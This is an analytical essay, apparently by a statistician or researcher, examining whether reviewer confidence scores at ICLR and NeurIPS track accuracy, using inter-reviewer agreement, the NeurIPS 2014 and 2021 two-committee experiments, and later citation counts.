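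Reviewers' higher agreement is a good sign if they learned something from the authors' replies, but not if they just conformed to their colleagues' views. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the effect of conformity alone. They generated papers of known quality and gave them first-round ratings as noisy as the real ones. For each of these ratings, they drew a final rating at random from real reviews that had started at the same rating and at a similar distance from the other reviewers' ratings, so the paper's quality played no part in the change. They then selected the top 32% of papers by average rating, before and after the changes, and counted how many were also in the top 32% by quality.

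| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in the first round | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Agreement after simulated changes | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Agreement after real changes | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Selected papers that belonged, before simulated changes | 62.8% | 61.3% |
| Selected papers that belonged, after simulated changes | 59.6% | 57.7% |

The simulation reproduced about three-fifths of the real gain in agreement, although no simulated reviewer learned anything and the selection of papers got worse. For example, a paper rated 3, 6 and 6 averages 5, below the 5.7 of a paper rated 5, 6 and 6. If the reviewer who gave the 3 raises it to 6 to match the others, the first paper's reviewers agree perfectly and its average rises to 6. It now ranks above the second paper because its average no longer includes the evidence from the low rating.

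Real discussions may do better, since reviewers can respond to what the authors say, and the simulation leaves two-fifths of the gain unexplained. But Arbuzov and colleagues point out that discussion hardly brought two independent committees at NeurIPS 2021 any closer. Their average ratings correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after.

The rise from 0.24 to 0.49 across confidence levels may therefore partly result from discussion among the reviewers. Agreement could also lead to higher confidence, if reviewers raise their confidence scores after finding that the others share their view.

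### First-round agreement by confidence

First-round ratings avoid these problems. Arbuzov and colleagues had such ratings for ICLR 2023, 2024 and 2025, which used the same review form and rating scale. They compared pairs of reviewers who both reported a confidence of 4 or 5 with pairs who both reported 1 to 3. The table gives each group's review noise and the agreement it implies.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
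|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, both at 4 or 5 | 2.72 | 3.18 | 3.93 |
| Noise, both at 1 to 3 | 4.03 | 5.06 | 5.10 |
| Agreement, both at 4 or 5 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Agreement, both at 1 to 3 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Pairs of confident reviewers agreed more in all three years. The gap is much smaller than the one between confidence levels 2 and 5 in the final ratings, partly because these groups are broad and consist mostly of 3s and 4s.

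One way to see what these correlations mean is to compare two papers twice, with a fresh reviewer for each paper each time. If ratings follow bell curves, the two comparisons put the papers in the same order with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

By this formula, two confident reviewers in 2023 would put two papers in the same order 59% of the time, and two less confident reviewers 56%, where coin tosses would give 50%. By 2025 the figures were 56.5% and 55%. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports a direct count from 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. Leaving out ties, independent reviewers put two papers in the same order 61% of the time, about what the formula gives for final ratings at ICLR.

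An older comparison seems to contradict the link between confidence and agreement. In *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2021) looked at papers whose reviewers had reported different confidence levels. They found that at ICLR 2017 to 2019, opinions diverged least between reviewers at levels 1 and 5, and they conclude that non-experts' opinions often differ relatively little from those of other reviewers.

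But their analysis measures how far one confidence group is from another, not how well two confident reviewers agree. Level 1 made up 0.8% of about 9,000 reviews, so probably only two or three dozen papers had reviewers at both extremes. One of their two measures adds up squared differences without dividing by the number of papers, which makes groups that share few papers look close. An unsure reviewer who gives scores near the middle of the scale will also seldom differ much from anyone.

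### Where the extra agreement comes from

Confident reviewers could agree more because their ratings of the same paper are closer together, or because the papers they rate differ more from one another. We would expect the first if confident reviewers were more accurate. Arbuzov and colleagues report the variance within papers and the variance between papers, in squared rating points.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
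|---|---|---|---|
| Among one paper's reviews, confidence 4 or 5 | 2.34 | 2.23 | 2.12 |
| Among one paper's reviews, confidence 1 to 3 | 2.02 | 1.96 | 1.82 |
| Between papers, confidence 4 or 5 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Between papers, confidence 1 to 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

Confident reviewers of the same paper were further apart in every year. Their higher agreement comes entirely from the larger variance between papers, as the 2023 figures show:

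- Confident reviewers: 0.86 / (0.86 + 2.34) = 0.27.
- Less confident reviewers: 0.50 / (0.50 + 2.02) = 0.20.
- Confident reviewers, if their papers had differed only as much as those of the less confident: 0.50 / (0.50 + 2.34) = 0.18.

Confident reviewers would have agreed slightly less than the others without the larger variance between papers. The same substitution gives an agreement of 0.15 in both 2024 and 2025, again lower than among the less confident reviewers.

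In these data, confident reviewers' ratings aren't closer to the score a paper would get from many reviewers like them. In 2023, the standard deviation around that score was about 1.5 points for confident reviewers and 1.4 for the others.

Reviewers can give similar ratings without telling good papers from bad. Two reviewers who give every paper a 5 never disagree, but their ratings don't help an area chair choose between papers. Less confident reviewers may do a milder version of this by keeping their ratings closer to the average. Suppose both groups judged equally varied papers, but the less confident reviewers shrank every departure from the average to about three-quarters of its size. That would multiply their variances by 0.58, enough to reduce a variance between papers from 0.86 to 0.50. Undoing the shrinkage raises the variance among their reviews of the same paper from 2.02 to 3.5,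 well above the confident reviewers' 2.34. In that case, confident reviewers are better at telling papers apart.

The other possibility is that both groups use the scale the same way, but papers with two confident reviewers varied more in merit. Confident reviewers' scores would then be slightly noisier than the others', and their higher agreement would come from the wider differences in merit among the papers they reviewed.

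The published variances fit both explanations, but the underlying data could distinguish between them. ICLR 2023 had 4,833 papers with ratings. Of these, 3,537 had at least two confident reviewers and 2,359 had at least two less confident ones, so at least 1,063 had two of each. The same calculation for all three years gives at least 5,847 papers. Both groups rated these papers, so any difference in variance between the groups would have to come from the reviewers rather than the papers. Arbuzov and colleagues don't report this comparison.

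### Stable confidence, falling agreement

Mean confidence barely changed over these three years (3.62, 3.64 and 3.66), and the share of reviews with a confidence of 4 or 5 stayed near 60%. But agreement among confident reviewers fell from 0.27 to 0.20, so a confident pair in 2025 agreed about as much as a less confident pair had in 2023.

Like the gap between the groups, the fall comes from the variance between papers, which dropped by more than a third in confident reviewers' ratings. Their ratings of the same paper became slightly less scattered, which on its own would have raised agreement. High ratings became rarer at every confidence level. At level 4, for example, the share of 8s and 10s dropped from 12.2% to 7.6%. Arbuzov and colleagues don't know whether the submissions had become more alike or reviewers had become reluctant to give high ratings.

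Reviewers could hardly have adjusted their confidence to this. Each sees only a few papers and can't tell how much the whole pool varies, and they rate how well they understood the paper, not how well they can rank it against thousands of others. As a result, a confidence score of 4 isn't equally reliable every year, and an area chair who learned in 2023 how far to trust it would have trusted it too much in 2025.

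Confidence and agreement also moved in opposite directions between 2021 and 2022. Wu, Xi and Zhang report that mean confidence at ICLR fell slightly, from 3.73 to 3.67. Huang estimates that the share of variation in final ratings that comes from the papers rose from 0.38 to 0.47, which means reviewers agreed more.

The advantage of confident reviewers also varied from year to year. Less confident pairs of reviewers had 1.48 times the noise of confident pairs in 2023, 1.59 times in 2024 and 1.30 times in 2025. Three years are too few to tell whether the drop in 2025 is part of a trend.

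### Easy papers and local habits

Some papers are easier to judge than others. If a paper's proof has an obvious hole, the reviewers will probably all be confident and all recommend rejection, even if none of them is especially good at reviewing. Their confidence would then reflect how easy the paper is to judge, but it wouldn't help an area chair decide which of them to believe.

This works only if reviewers of the same paper tend to have similar confidence, and there is weak evidence that they do. When Huang added confidence as a predictor of ratings to a model of 53,732 ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2022, the estimated share of variation due to the papers fell by 0.016 to 0.030. If confidence differed only among reviewers of the same paper, that share should have risen slightly. But the effect is small, and the model assumes that confident and unconfident reviewers are equally noisy, so it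 can't test whether the confident ones are more precise.

Easy papers would also need to have a large effect to explain the whole gap. The two groups shared at least 1,063 papers in 2023, and the variance in merit among those papers was the same for both groups. Suppose it was 0.68, halfway between 0.50 and 0.86. If average ratings were similar throughout, the variance among the remaining papers would have to be about 0.94 in the confident group and 0.35 in the other. That is possible, but paper selection is more plausible as part of the explanation than as all of it.

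Confident reviewers could also agree more because grading habits differ between research areas. If reviewers in one area are generous, all of its papers get higher ratings, and the difference counts as variance between papers. Specialists probably know their area's habits better than outsiders, so they would agree more even if they were no better at judging the work. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Xu and colleagues, which found that papers with the same score have very different chances of acceptance depending on their topic, so habits or standards do seem to differ. Comparing more and less confident reviewers within each area would show how much of the gap in agreement this explains, but Arbuzov and colleagues pool all areas.

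### Shared training and shared mistakes

Psychological research gives a reason to expect confident people to agree even when they are wrong. *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments* describes experiments in which people chose between two answers and stated their confidence. The researchers deliberately included many questions that most people get wrong. People were more confident in the more popular answers, so they were more confident when they were right only on questions where the popular answer was correct, and on the others they were more confident when they were wrong. *Subjective Confidence in the Response to Personality Questions* adds that this pattern held across about 20 tasks, and that confidence predicted whether the majority would give the same answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct.

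The proposed explanation is that people think of several considerations, choose the answer that most of them support, and feel confident if they all point to the same answer. People with similar experience draw on the same considerations, so they usually reach the same answer. Specialists in one field have read the same papers and learned the same rules of thumb. If they all learned that a certain method never works, they may confidently reject the first paper showing that it works.

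These experiments used two-choice quizzes, so they are only indirect evidence about peer review. Shah and colleagues' comparison of invited and volunteer reviewers at NIPS 2016 didn't show a strong effect of training either, though it was too small to rule out a moderate one.

Language models show more clearly that reviewers can agree without being accurate. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), three models and a group of human experts judged the same comments from reviews of papers in *Nature* and related journals. Chance-corrected agreement on whether a comment was significant was 0.83 to 0.88 between models, but only 0.43 to 0.55 between models and experts. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* also finds that AI reviewers tend to write similar reviews. Since models nearly always report high confidence, two AI reviews of the same paper could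 raise agreement among confident reviewers without improving accuracy. This can't explain the gap at ICLR 2023, because those first-round reviews were already online on 5 November 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

A calculation with the 2023 variances shows how much shared mistakes could matter. The correlation between a rating and a paper's merit is the square root of merit's share of the rating's total variance. That total is 0.86 + 2.34 = 3.20 for confident reviewers and 0.50 + 2.02 = 2.52 for the others. Assume that everything the less confident reviewers have in common reflects merit. Their ratings then correlate with merit at √(0.50/2.52) = 0.45. For the confident reviewers, the answer depends on what their extra variance between papers consists of:

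- If all 0.86 reflects merit, the correlation is √(0.86/3.20) = 0.52, and the confident reviewers are more accurate.
- If only 0.50 reflects merit and the other 0.36 is a shared prejudice, the correlation is √(0.50/3.20) = 0.40, and they are less accurate.

The two groups are equally accurate when about 0.64 of the 0.86 that confident reviewers have in common reflects merit. Confident reviewers are therefore no more accurate than the others if shared error makes up just a quarter or so of what they have in common. Agreement would be 0.27 in all of these cases, so we need a standard that doesn't come from the reviewers to determine which case is right.

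## What the two-committee experiments show

A second committee is a more independent standard than a paper's other reviewers, because its members take no part in the first committee's discussion. NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its papers to two committees in 2014 and again in 2021. Neither published analysis of the decisions compares confident reviewers with less confident ones, and the later studies by Huang and Arbuzov and colleagues use only the overall results. The published results therefore give an upper limit on reviewers' average accuracy, but they don't show whether confident reviewers are more accurate.

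### How the experiments worked

Cortes and Lawrence, the program chairs of the 2014 conference, describe their experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random to be reviewed by two committees. They assigned reviewers to the committees at random, but assigned area chairs by hand so that both committees had enough expertise in every subject. Each committee handled the selected papers separately, with at least three reviewers per paper. Authors knew their papers were being reviewed twice because they had to reply to two sets of reviews. Area chairs also knew which papers were duplicates, but reviewers didn't. Cortes and Lawrence told the area chairs not to give these papers special treatment, but can't rule out that some did. The conference accepted a duplicated paper if either committee decided to accept it.

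The 2021 organisers hid the experiment better. They gave each selected paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then split these people at random between two copies of the paper (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*). Each copy had a different senior area chair, and anyone recruited later to review one copy could not review the other. Nobody on either committee knew about the duplication. Authors found out just before the first reviews arrived, when 882 duplicated papers were still under review. The organisers asked them to keep it secret and to answer each set of reviews independently.

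If the two committees disagreed, the conference accepted the paper unless it had a "fatal flaw". This rule let in 92 papers that would otherwise have been rejected. Four papers that one committee had accepted were rejected because of a fatal flaw. In two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, so they set joint conditions for acceptance, and both papers were eventually accepted.

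Some authors put more work into their replies for the copy that seemed more likely to succeed. For 50 papers, they commented only on the copy with the higher average rating. This could have made the committees disagree more, and may have hidden some of the effect of discussion, which raised the correlation between the committees' average ratings only from 0.575 to 0.586.

### How often the committees disagreed

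| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated papers | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Acceptances that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Rejections that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

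The 2014 figures leave out four papers that didn't complete the process. The chance figures are the rates at which the committees would disagree if both picked papers at random. In 2021 the committees accepted 22.7% of the papers on average, so picking at random, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1% of them.

In either year, a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers, but the 2014 figure is imprecise. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee that year would have accepted between 38% and 64% of the same papers.

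The 580 papers that neither committee accepted in 2021 include 118 that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. These 118 count as agreement even though neither committee decided on them. Huang leaves them out, which raises the disagreement to 203 of 764 papers, or 26.6%. The acceptance rate also rises, to 26.2%, which raises the disagreement expected by chance to 38.7%. Without the withdrawn papers, the committees disagreed 31% less often than expected by chance, compared with 34% less often when those papers are included.

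The two committees also rarely agreed on which papers to endorse strongly. NeurIPS picks its best papers for talks, called orals and spotlights, and presents the other accepted papers as posters. One committee recommended 29 of the duplicated papers for talks and the other recommended 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Each committee rejected more than half of the other's spotlights, 13 in each case.

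### A ceiling on average accuracy

If every paper has a right decision, one committee must be wrong whenever the two disagree. The 2021 committees disagreed on 203 of the 764 papers that weren't withdrawn, so at least 203 of their 1,528 decisions, or 13%, were wrong. The real figure could be much higher, because both committees can make the same mistake. As Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees that accepted the papers with the most references would agree with each other and still be wrong.

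The correlation between the committees' ratings gives a ceiling for individual reviewers. If each committee has n reviewers who work independently, and two single ratings of a paper correlate at r, the committees' average ratings correlate at

R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r), so that r = R / (n − (n − 1)R).

Huang found that NeurIPS 2021 papers with public reviews usually had four. With n = 4 and the correlation of 0.575 before discussion, r is 0.25, close to the first-round agreement of 0.24 at ICLR 2023. If merit alone made two reviewers' ratings similar, a single rating would correlate with merit at √0.25 = 0.50, and any shared prejudice would lower that figure.

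This ceiling applies to the average reviewer and is very weak evidence about differences between reviewers. At NeurIPS 2021, about 60% of confidence scores were a 4 or a 5. If the other 40% of reviewers had guessed at random, the confident reviewers' ratings could have correlated with merit at 0.50/0.60 = 0.83 and still produced the same results. Two equally accurate groups could also have produced them. The first case is unrealistic, since less confident reviewers at ICLR agree with each other to some extent, but the experiment's overall results can't rule it out.

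The experiment also shows why agreement within a committee is a poor substitute for a second committee. Huang built a model of ICLR's final ratings and used it to predict how often two committees of four would disagree. For 2021 it predicted 21.9%, well below the 26.6% at NeurIPS. One likely reason is that reviewers' ratings move closer together during discussion, and this agreement counts in the model as evidence of the paper's quality. But area chairs' decisions are somewhat unpredictable, and when Huang added that to the model, the prediction rose to 25.7%. The two conferences may also differ in other ways.

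### How much of a rating is opinion?

Cortes and Lawrence estimated how much of the variation in the 2014 ratings came from the papers and how much from the reviewers. They split each rating into three parts:

rating = the paper's quality + the reviewer's offset + the reviewer's opinion of this paper.

The offset is how much more generously or harshly a reviewer rates all papers than others do. The opinion is whatever remains, which no other reviewer shares. The researchers assumed that all three parts follow bell curves and chose the variances that best fit about 6,000 ratings: 1.28 for quality, 0.24 for the offset and 1.27 for opinion. When the offset is removed, which is a form of rating-scale calibration, opinion accounts for 1.27 / (1.28 + 1.27), or half of the remaining variance, and Cortes and Lawrence call this half subjective.

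The model uses the same "subjective" term for a reviewer who disagrees with the others because they care more about novelty than rigour and for one who disagrees because they misread a proof. It also assumes that the variance of this term is the same for every reviewer, whatever their confidence score. Letting the variance differ between confidence levels would show whether it is lower for confident reviewers.

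The estimate of one half may also be too low. Cortes and Lawrence compare the model's correlation, 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27) = 0.50, with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average ratings, and consider the two consistent. But 0.50 is the correlation between two single reviews. Averaging three reviews cuts the variance of opinion to a third, so the model implies that the committees' averages should correlate at

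1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) = 0.75.

The observed 0.55 is about three standard errors lower. It implies that two single reviews from different committees would correlate at 0.29, so opinion makes up about 71% of the variance.

The difference changes how much agreement to expect between two committees' decisions. Cortes and Lawrence simulated a conference in which half the variance was subjective and each paper had three reviewers. A second committee would accept about 63% of the same papers in their simulation, which is near the top of their range for the real experiment. A correlation of 0.55 implies about 51% if the averages follow bell curves and each committee accepts a quarter of papers, and this is almost exactly the share observed. The gap is again most likely due to discussion, which brings members of one committee closer to each other but not to the other committee. The duplicated papers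 may also have varied less in quality than the rest.

### Confidence in the 2014 experiment

The 2014 analysis compares the two committees' confidence scores, though it doesn't split decisions by confidence. The committees' average confidence scores for the same paper had a correlation of 0.39, with a standard error of 0.07. The two committees had different reviewers, so something about the paper must affect how confident its reviewers are. By the same formula as before, with three reviewers on each committee, about 18% of the variation in individual confidence scores comes from the paper.

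Cortes and Lawrence think this happens because reviewers are more confident when a paper is clearly written. They suggest the same explanation for a link between confidence and later citations. Subject matter could also contribute, for example if reviewers tend to be less confident about theory papers than experimental ones. In either case, this is better evidence than the ICLR data that confidence depends partly on how easy a paper is to judge. A fair test of the confidence score therefore has to compare reviewers of the same paper.

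Reviews that arrived after the 2014 deadline were shorter and more generous, and their average confidence was about 0.1 lower. The correlation between the two committees' ratings fell as late reviews came in and recovered during discussion, as one would expect if less confident reviews were noisier. But the experiment was too small to show whether late reviews reduced the correlation, and such a small gap in confidence could hardly explain the drop. Haste could have lowered both confidence and accuracy.

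### Were area chairs right to be unsure?

The closest evidence on certainty from 2021 comes from the area chairs, who marked which decisions could move up or down a grade. The organisers used these marks to check whether the disagreements involved decisions that the chairs themselves considered close. In a recount, they treated a split as consistent if the accepting chair had marked the acceptance as one that could move down, or if the rejecting chair had marked the rejection as one that could move up and the other committee had accepted the paper as an ordinary poster. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that disagreement fell from 23.0% to 16.0%, which removes about 62 of the 203 splits.

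Part of this fall is automatic, because the recount can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. Suppose chairs had randomly marked 20% of acceptances and 10% of rejections as movable. At least one of the two decisions would then be marked in 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28% of splits, and disagreement would fall to 16.6%. The marks are informative only if chairs marked decisions as movable more often when the other committee disagreed with those decisions.

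The organisers also turned every acceptance that the chairs had marked as able to move down into a rejection, then compared the committees again. The committees had disagreed about 35% less than expected by chance in their actual decisions, but only 25% less in the stricter ones. If both committees had raised the same bar by a moderate amount, this figure should have dropped by only a couple of points. Rejecting about a quarter of each committee's acceptances at random would have lowered it to 25%. So unless the chairs had marked many more than a quarter of the acceptances, their marks did little to identify the ones that another committee would overturn.

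Some marks were out of date, which would make the marks look less informative than they were. In nine cases, a chair seems to have changed an acceptance to a rejection late in the process without updating the mark, so the rejected paper was still marked as one that could "move down". The marks also measure how close a decision was, whereas the confidence score concerns how well one reviewer understood the paper.

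### When the committees saw each other's reviews

After the decisions, the organisers let the area chairs and senior area chairs of the 203 papers that received different decisions read the other committee's reviews and discussion, then asked what they thought. In 48% of the responses, they called the paper borderline and said there had been no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they preferred the other committee's.

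These answers suggest that the chairs were overconfident. Of the answers that took a side, 87% favoured the respondent's own committee. But if a split paper has a right decision, only one of its two committees made it, so only about half of the chairs could be right to prefer their own. The responses don't represent both sides equally, though. The organisers received feedback on 99 papers but heard from both committees on only 18, and they suspect that respondents had also been more careful during reviewing. Some of these papers may also have no right decision, because the committees valued different things.

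Some splits were genuine disagreements rather than close calls. Beygelzimer and colleagues describe reviewers disagreeing about the value of a contribution or the severity of its limitations, including expert reviewers in a few difficult cases. Sometimes members of the same committee were also divided, which gave the area chair some warning that another committee might decide differently.

In some other splits, one committee found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work. These cases are the most useful for judging accuracy because we can check who was right. It would be especially interesting to know how confident the reviewers who missed the problem were.

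### A direct test of the confidence score

The 2021 data could answer the question directly. For each review of a duplicated paper, one would take the first-round rating, x, and compare it with the average first-round rating from the other committee, ȳ. If reviewers at a given confidence level have an error variance of V, the other committee's reviewers have a variance of W, and there are n of them, then the average squared distance is

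average of (x − ȳ)² = V + W/n.

W/n appears because the other committee's average is itself noisy. That noise is the same for every reviewer of the paper, so comparing a more confident reviewer with a less confident one on the same committee cancels it out. The comparison also prevents easy papers from making confident reviewers seem more accurate.

Judging reviewers only by how far their ratings are from the second committee's could give the wrong answer, because it favours reviewers who rate every paper near the middle of the scale. Confident reviewers' ratings were slightly more spread out at ICLR, so they might well be further from the second committee's even if confident reviewers were better at telling good papers from bad.

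A second measure avoids this problem. It is the correlation between each group's ratings and ȳ, calculated only on papers that had both a confident and a less confident reviewer on the same committee. Shrinking all of one group's ratings towards the average by the same proportion doesn't change its correlation. Both groups rate the same papers, so differences in the range of quality can't explain the result.

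The experiment may be just large enough to detect a difference between confident and less confident reviewers. With four reviewers per paper on each committee, 882 papers would have about 7,000 reviews. If the two groups differed as much as they did at ICLR 2023, their scores' correlations with the other committee's average would be about 0.39 and 0.34. That gap would be only slightly larger than the margin of error, so failing to detect a difference would be weak evidence that none exists.

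### Which reviews are public

Outsiders can't run the full test because most reviews of rejected papers are private. According to McCallum, Bok and Beygelzimer's *OpenReview NeurIPS 2021 Summary Report*, only about 2% of rejected papers' authors chose to make their papers and reviews public. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2021 Venue Overview* lists 2,467 papers with public ratings and confidence scores, 133 of which were rejected.

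At least one committee accepted about 300 of the duplicated papers. Even if both sets of reviews are public for all of them, this sample overrepresents disagreement, because the committees split on two-thirds of these papers, compared with about a quarter of all duplicated papers that reached a decision. The missing papers would also make confident critics look less accurate than they are, and confident reviewers tend to be slightly more critical. Suppose a confident reviewer finds a real flaw. If the second committee finds it too, both reject the paper and the reviews stay private. If the second committee misses it and accepts the paper, the reviews become public, and the confident reviewer appears to be far from the other committee's view.

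A narrower test should avoid most of this bias. It would use only papers that the first committee accepted, and compare how well the ratings from that committee's confident reviewers and its other reviewers predict the second committee's average rating. These papers became public whatever the second committee decided, apart from a handful with fatal flaws, so the second committee's opinion has almost no effect on which papers are included. Repeating the analysis with the committees swapped would bring the total to about 400 acceptances. But the test would reveal little about confident rejections, which may be more reliable than confident acceptances.

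The NeurIPS organisers could run the full test without publishing any reviews. They have the private reviews, and must have saved the first-round ratings to calculate the pre-discussion correlation. They would only need to release the results for each confidence level.

ICLR could do better still, because it publishes the reviews of rejected papers. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that it run a two-committee experiment to measure the effects of replies and discussion. ICLR 2027 had 40,458 reviewed papers, so sending a tenth of them to two committees would give more than four times as many duplicated papers as NeurIPS had in 2021. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that the first round of reviews took 188 working years, and the experiment would add about 19.

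## Confidence and later citations

Citations offer another standard for judging reviews because they come from outside the committee and are easy to count for thousands of papers. By this standard, confidence tracks accuracy only if ratings predict citations better when reviewers are more confident. A correlation between confidence and citations wouldn't show this, because a reviewer can be confident about a paper that is later highly cited and still have given it a low rating. Published studies have measured that correlation, but not whether ratings predict citations better when confidence is higher.

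### The regression that would answer the question

A few papers collect most of the citations, so researchers usually work with logarithms. A suitable regression is

log₁₀(1 + citations) = a + b × rating + c × confidence + d × rating × confidence + error,

where rating and confidence are differences from their averages.

- a is the expected value for a paper with an average rating and average confidence.
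- b is the increase for each extra rating point when confidence is average.
- c is the increase for each extra level of confidence when the rating is average.
- d, the interaction, is how much the effect of a rating point grows with each extra level of confidence. The slope for ratings is b + d × confidence.

With invented values of b = 0.05 and d = 0.02, the slope is 0.07 for reviewers one level above average confidence and 0.03 for those one level below. An extra rating point then goes with about 17% more citations for the more confident reviewers and 7% more for the less confident ones.

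A positive c is not evidence of accuracy, because clear papers may both make reviewers more confident and attract more readers. Confident reviewers also give lower ratings. Wang and colleagues found that ratings at ICLR from 2017 to 2019 averaged 5.7 at confidence level 1 and 5.0 at level 5, so a 6 from a very confident reviewer may suggest a better paper than a 6 from an unsure one. If confident reviewers lower every rating by the same amount, that changes c but not d.

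Even d can miss a difference in accuracy. Take the two reviewers from earlier whose impressions had error variances of 1 and 4, at a conference where merit has a variance of 1. If each moves their ratings towards the average to allow for their own error, an extra rating point from either reviewer means one more point of merit on average. The slopes are then equal and d is zero, but the well-informed reviewer's ratings correlate with merit at 0.71 and the other's at 0.45. A better test would first divide the ratings at each confidence level by their standard deviation, which in effect compares correlations. Like the test proposed for the two-committee data, it would use only papers that had both kinds of reviewer.

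### The NeurIPS 2014 papers, seven years later

Cortes and Lawrence used the search engine Semantic Scholar to look up all 414 papers accepted at the 2014 conference, including those outside the two-committee experiment. They correlated the logarithm above, their measure of impact, with three scores averaged over each paper's reviewers: the rating (corrected for harsh and generous reviewers), the confidence score, and a separate impact score. Reviewers used the impact score to mark a paper as either incremental or different enough to have a major effect on part of the field.

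Rejected papers were harder to trace because authors often revise and rename them. Cortes and Lawrence searched for papers with similar titles that listed the original submitter as an author. They found 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers. Other venues had published 427 of these, 177 were only on the preprint server arXiv, and 76 were online with no sign of a venue.

| Papers | Score | Correlation with citations | Standard error |
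|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Rating | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Accepted | Impact score | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Accepted | Confidence score | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Rejected, traced | Rating | 0.22 | 0.04 |

Among accepted papers, the rating barely predicted citations. The confidence score was the best predictor of the three, but it accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the logarithm of citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. Reviewers also missed some very strong papers, and the most cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

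The 584 rejected papers that could not be traced probably have few citations. If they also had the lowest ratings, the true correlation among rejected papers is higher than 0.22.

### Restricted range

Part of the contrast between accepted and rejected papers is a statistical effect. A conference accepts papers largely because of their ratings, so accepted papers all have fairly high ratings, and the small differences between them are mostly noise. Height would predict success poorly among professional basketball players for the same reason. Arbuzov and colleagues note that research on grant review calls this effect range restriction.

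If ratings and the logarithm of citations follow bell curves, one correlation holds across all submissions, and the conference accepts the top quarter by rating, then a correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers implies 0.29 across all submissions and 0.15 among the accepted ones. The observed correlation among accepted papers, 0.05, is about two standard errors below 0.15, so range restriction explains a good part of the gap but perhaps not all of it. Area chairs may account for some of the rest, because they don't follow the ratings exactly, and a paper they accept despite a low rating probably had some other strength that persuaded them.

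This also makes the comparison between ratings and confidence unfair. Conferences select papers largely by rating and hardly at all by confidence, so the accepted papers keep most of the original range of confidence scores but not of ratings. Among all submissions, ratings could easily predict citations as well as confidence does, or better.

Confident reviewers also tend to give lower ratings, so each score slightly obscures the other's relationship with citations. If the ICLR 2023 correlation between the two scores (−0.115) applied to the 2014 averages, putting both into one regression would raise the standardised coefficient only from 0.05 to 0.08 for ratings and from 0.25 to 0.26 for confidence.

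### Why confidence might predict citations

Cortes and Lawrence again point to clarity, which could make reviewers confident and later attract citations. The two committees' confidence scores for the same paper correlated at 0.39. If confidence is linked to citations only through what those scores have in common, that shared part correlates with citations at about 0.25/√0.39 = 0.40. This estimate is rough because the 0.39 includes rejected papers, but it suggests that the paper's own characteristics matter quite a lot.

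Factors other than clarity could also link confidence to citations. In a crowded subject, a conference can find reviewers who know the literature well, and so rate their confidence highly, and many people might cite the paper. Papers in a small subject would get unsure reviewers and few citations even if they were well written. Early publicity could have a similar effect. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) found that more than a quarter of the ICML 2023 papers it followed were on arXiv before the submission deadline, and more than half before authors received their reviews. A reviewer who has already seen a paper online may feel more confident reviewing it, and a paper that circulates early has more time to collect citations.

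All of these explanations concern c. None requires a confident reviewer's rating to be any better than an unsure reviewer's.

### Ratings and citations at other conferences

Casati, Marchese and colleagues studied the question in *Reviewing peer review* (2010), before the large machine learning conferences published their reviews. They ranked the accepted papers of a 2003 computer science conference by reviewers' marks and again by citations, then counted how many of the k most cited papers were missing from the k best reviewed. If the two rankings of n papers were unrelated, the expected share missing would be 1 − k/n. With 100 papers and k = 30, that is 70%, or 21 of the 30 most cited papers. The share they observed stayed close to the expected share as k varied, and they report similar results for their other conferences. Ragone et al. (2011) extended the work to ten conferences with about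 9,000 reviews and again found very little correlation. Casati and colleagues left out rejected papers, which had either not appeared or appeared in a different form, so range restriction applies here too. They accept that review may only be meant to filter out bad papers.

Larger samples show a weak positive link. Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research*, correlated average ratings with the logarithm of citations per month for accepted papers that had at least one citation:

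| Conference | Papers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2018–2023 | 4,920 | 0.15 |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 2,285 | 0.09 |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 2,553 | 0.09 |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 2,963 | 0.10 |

The correlation in single ICLR years ranged from 0.12 to 0.19. The 2014 result of 0.05 is compatible with the later NeurIPS figures, so there was probably a small correlation that year too, but 414 papers were too few to detect it.

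*ReviewGuard* (2026) reports a far stronger link. It splits 2,365 papers at the median number of citations and finds that human ratings put 74% of them in the correct half. If ratings and citations both followed bell curves, that would require a correlation of nearly 0.7. Mixing accepted and rejected papers would strengthen the link by widening the range of ratings and including any citations that acceptance itself brings, but even that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

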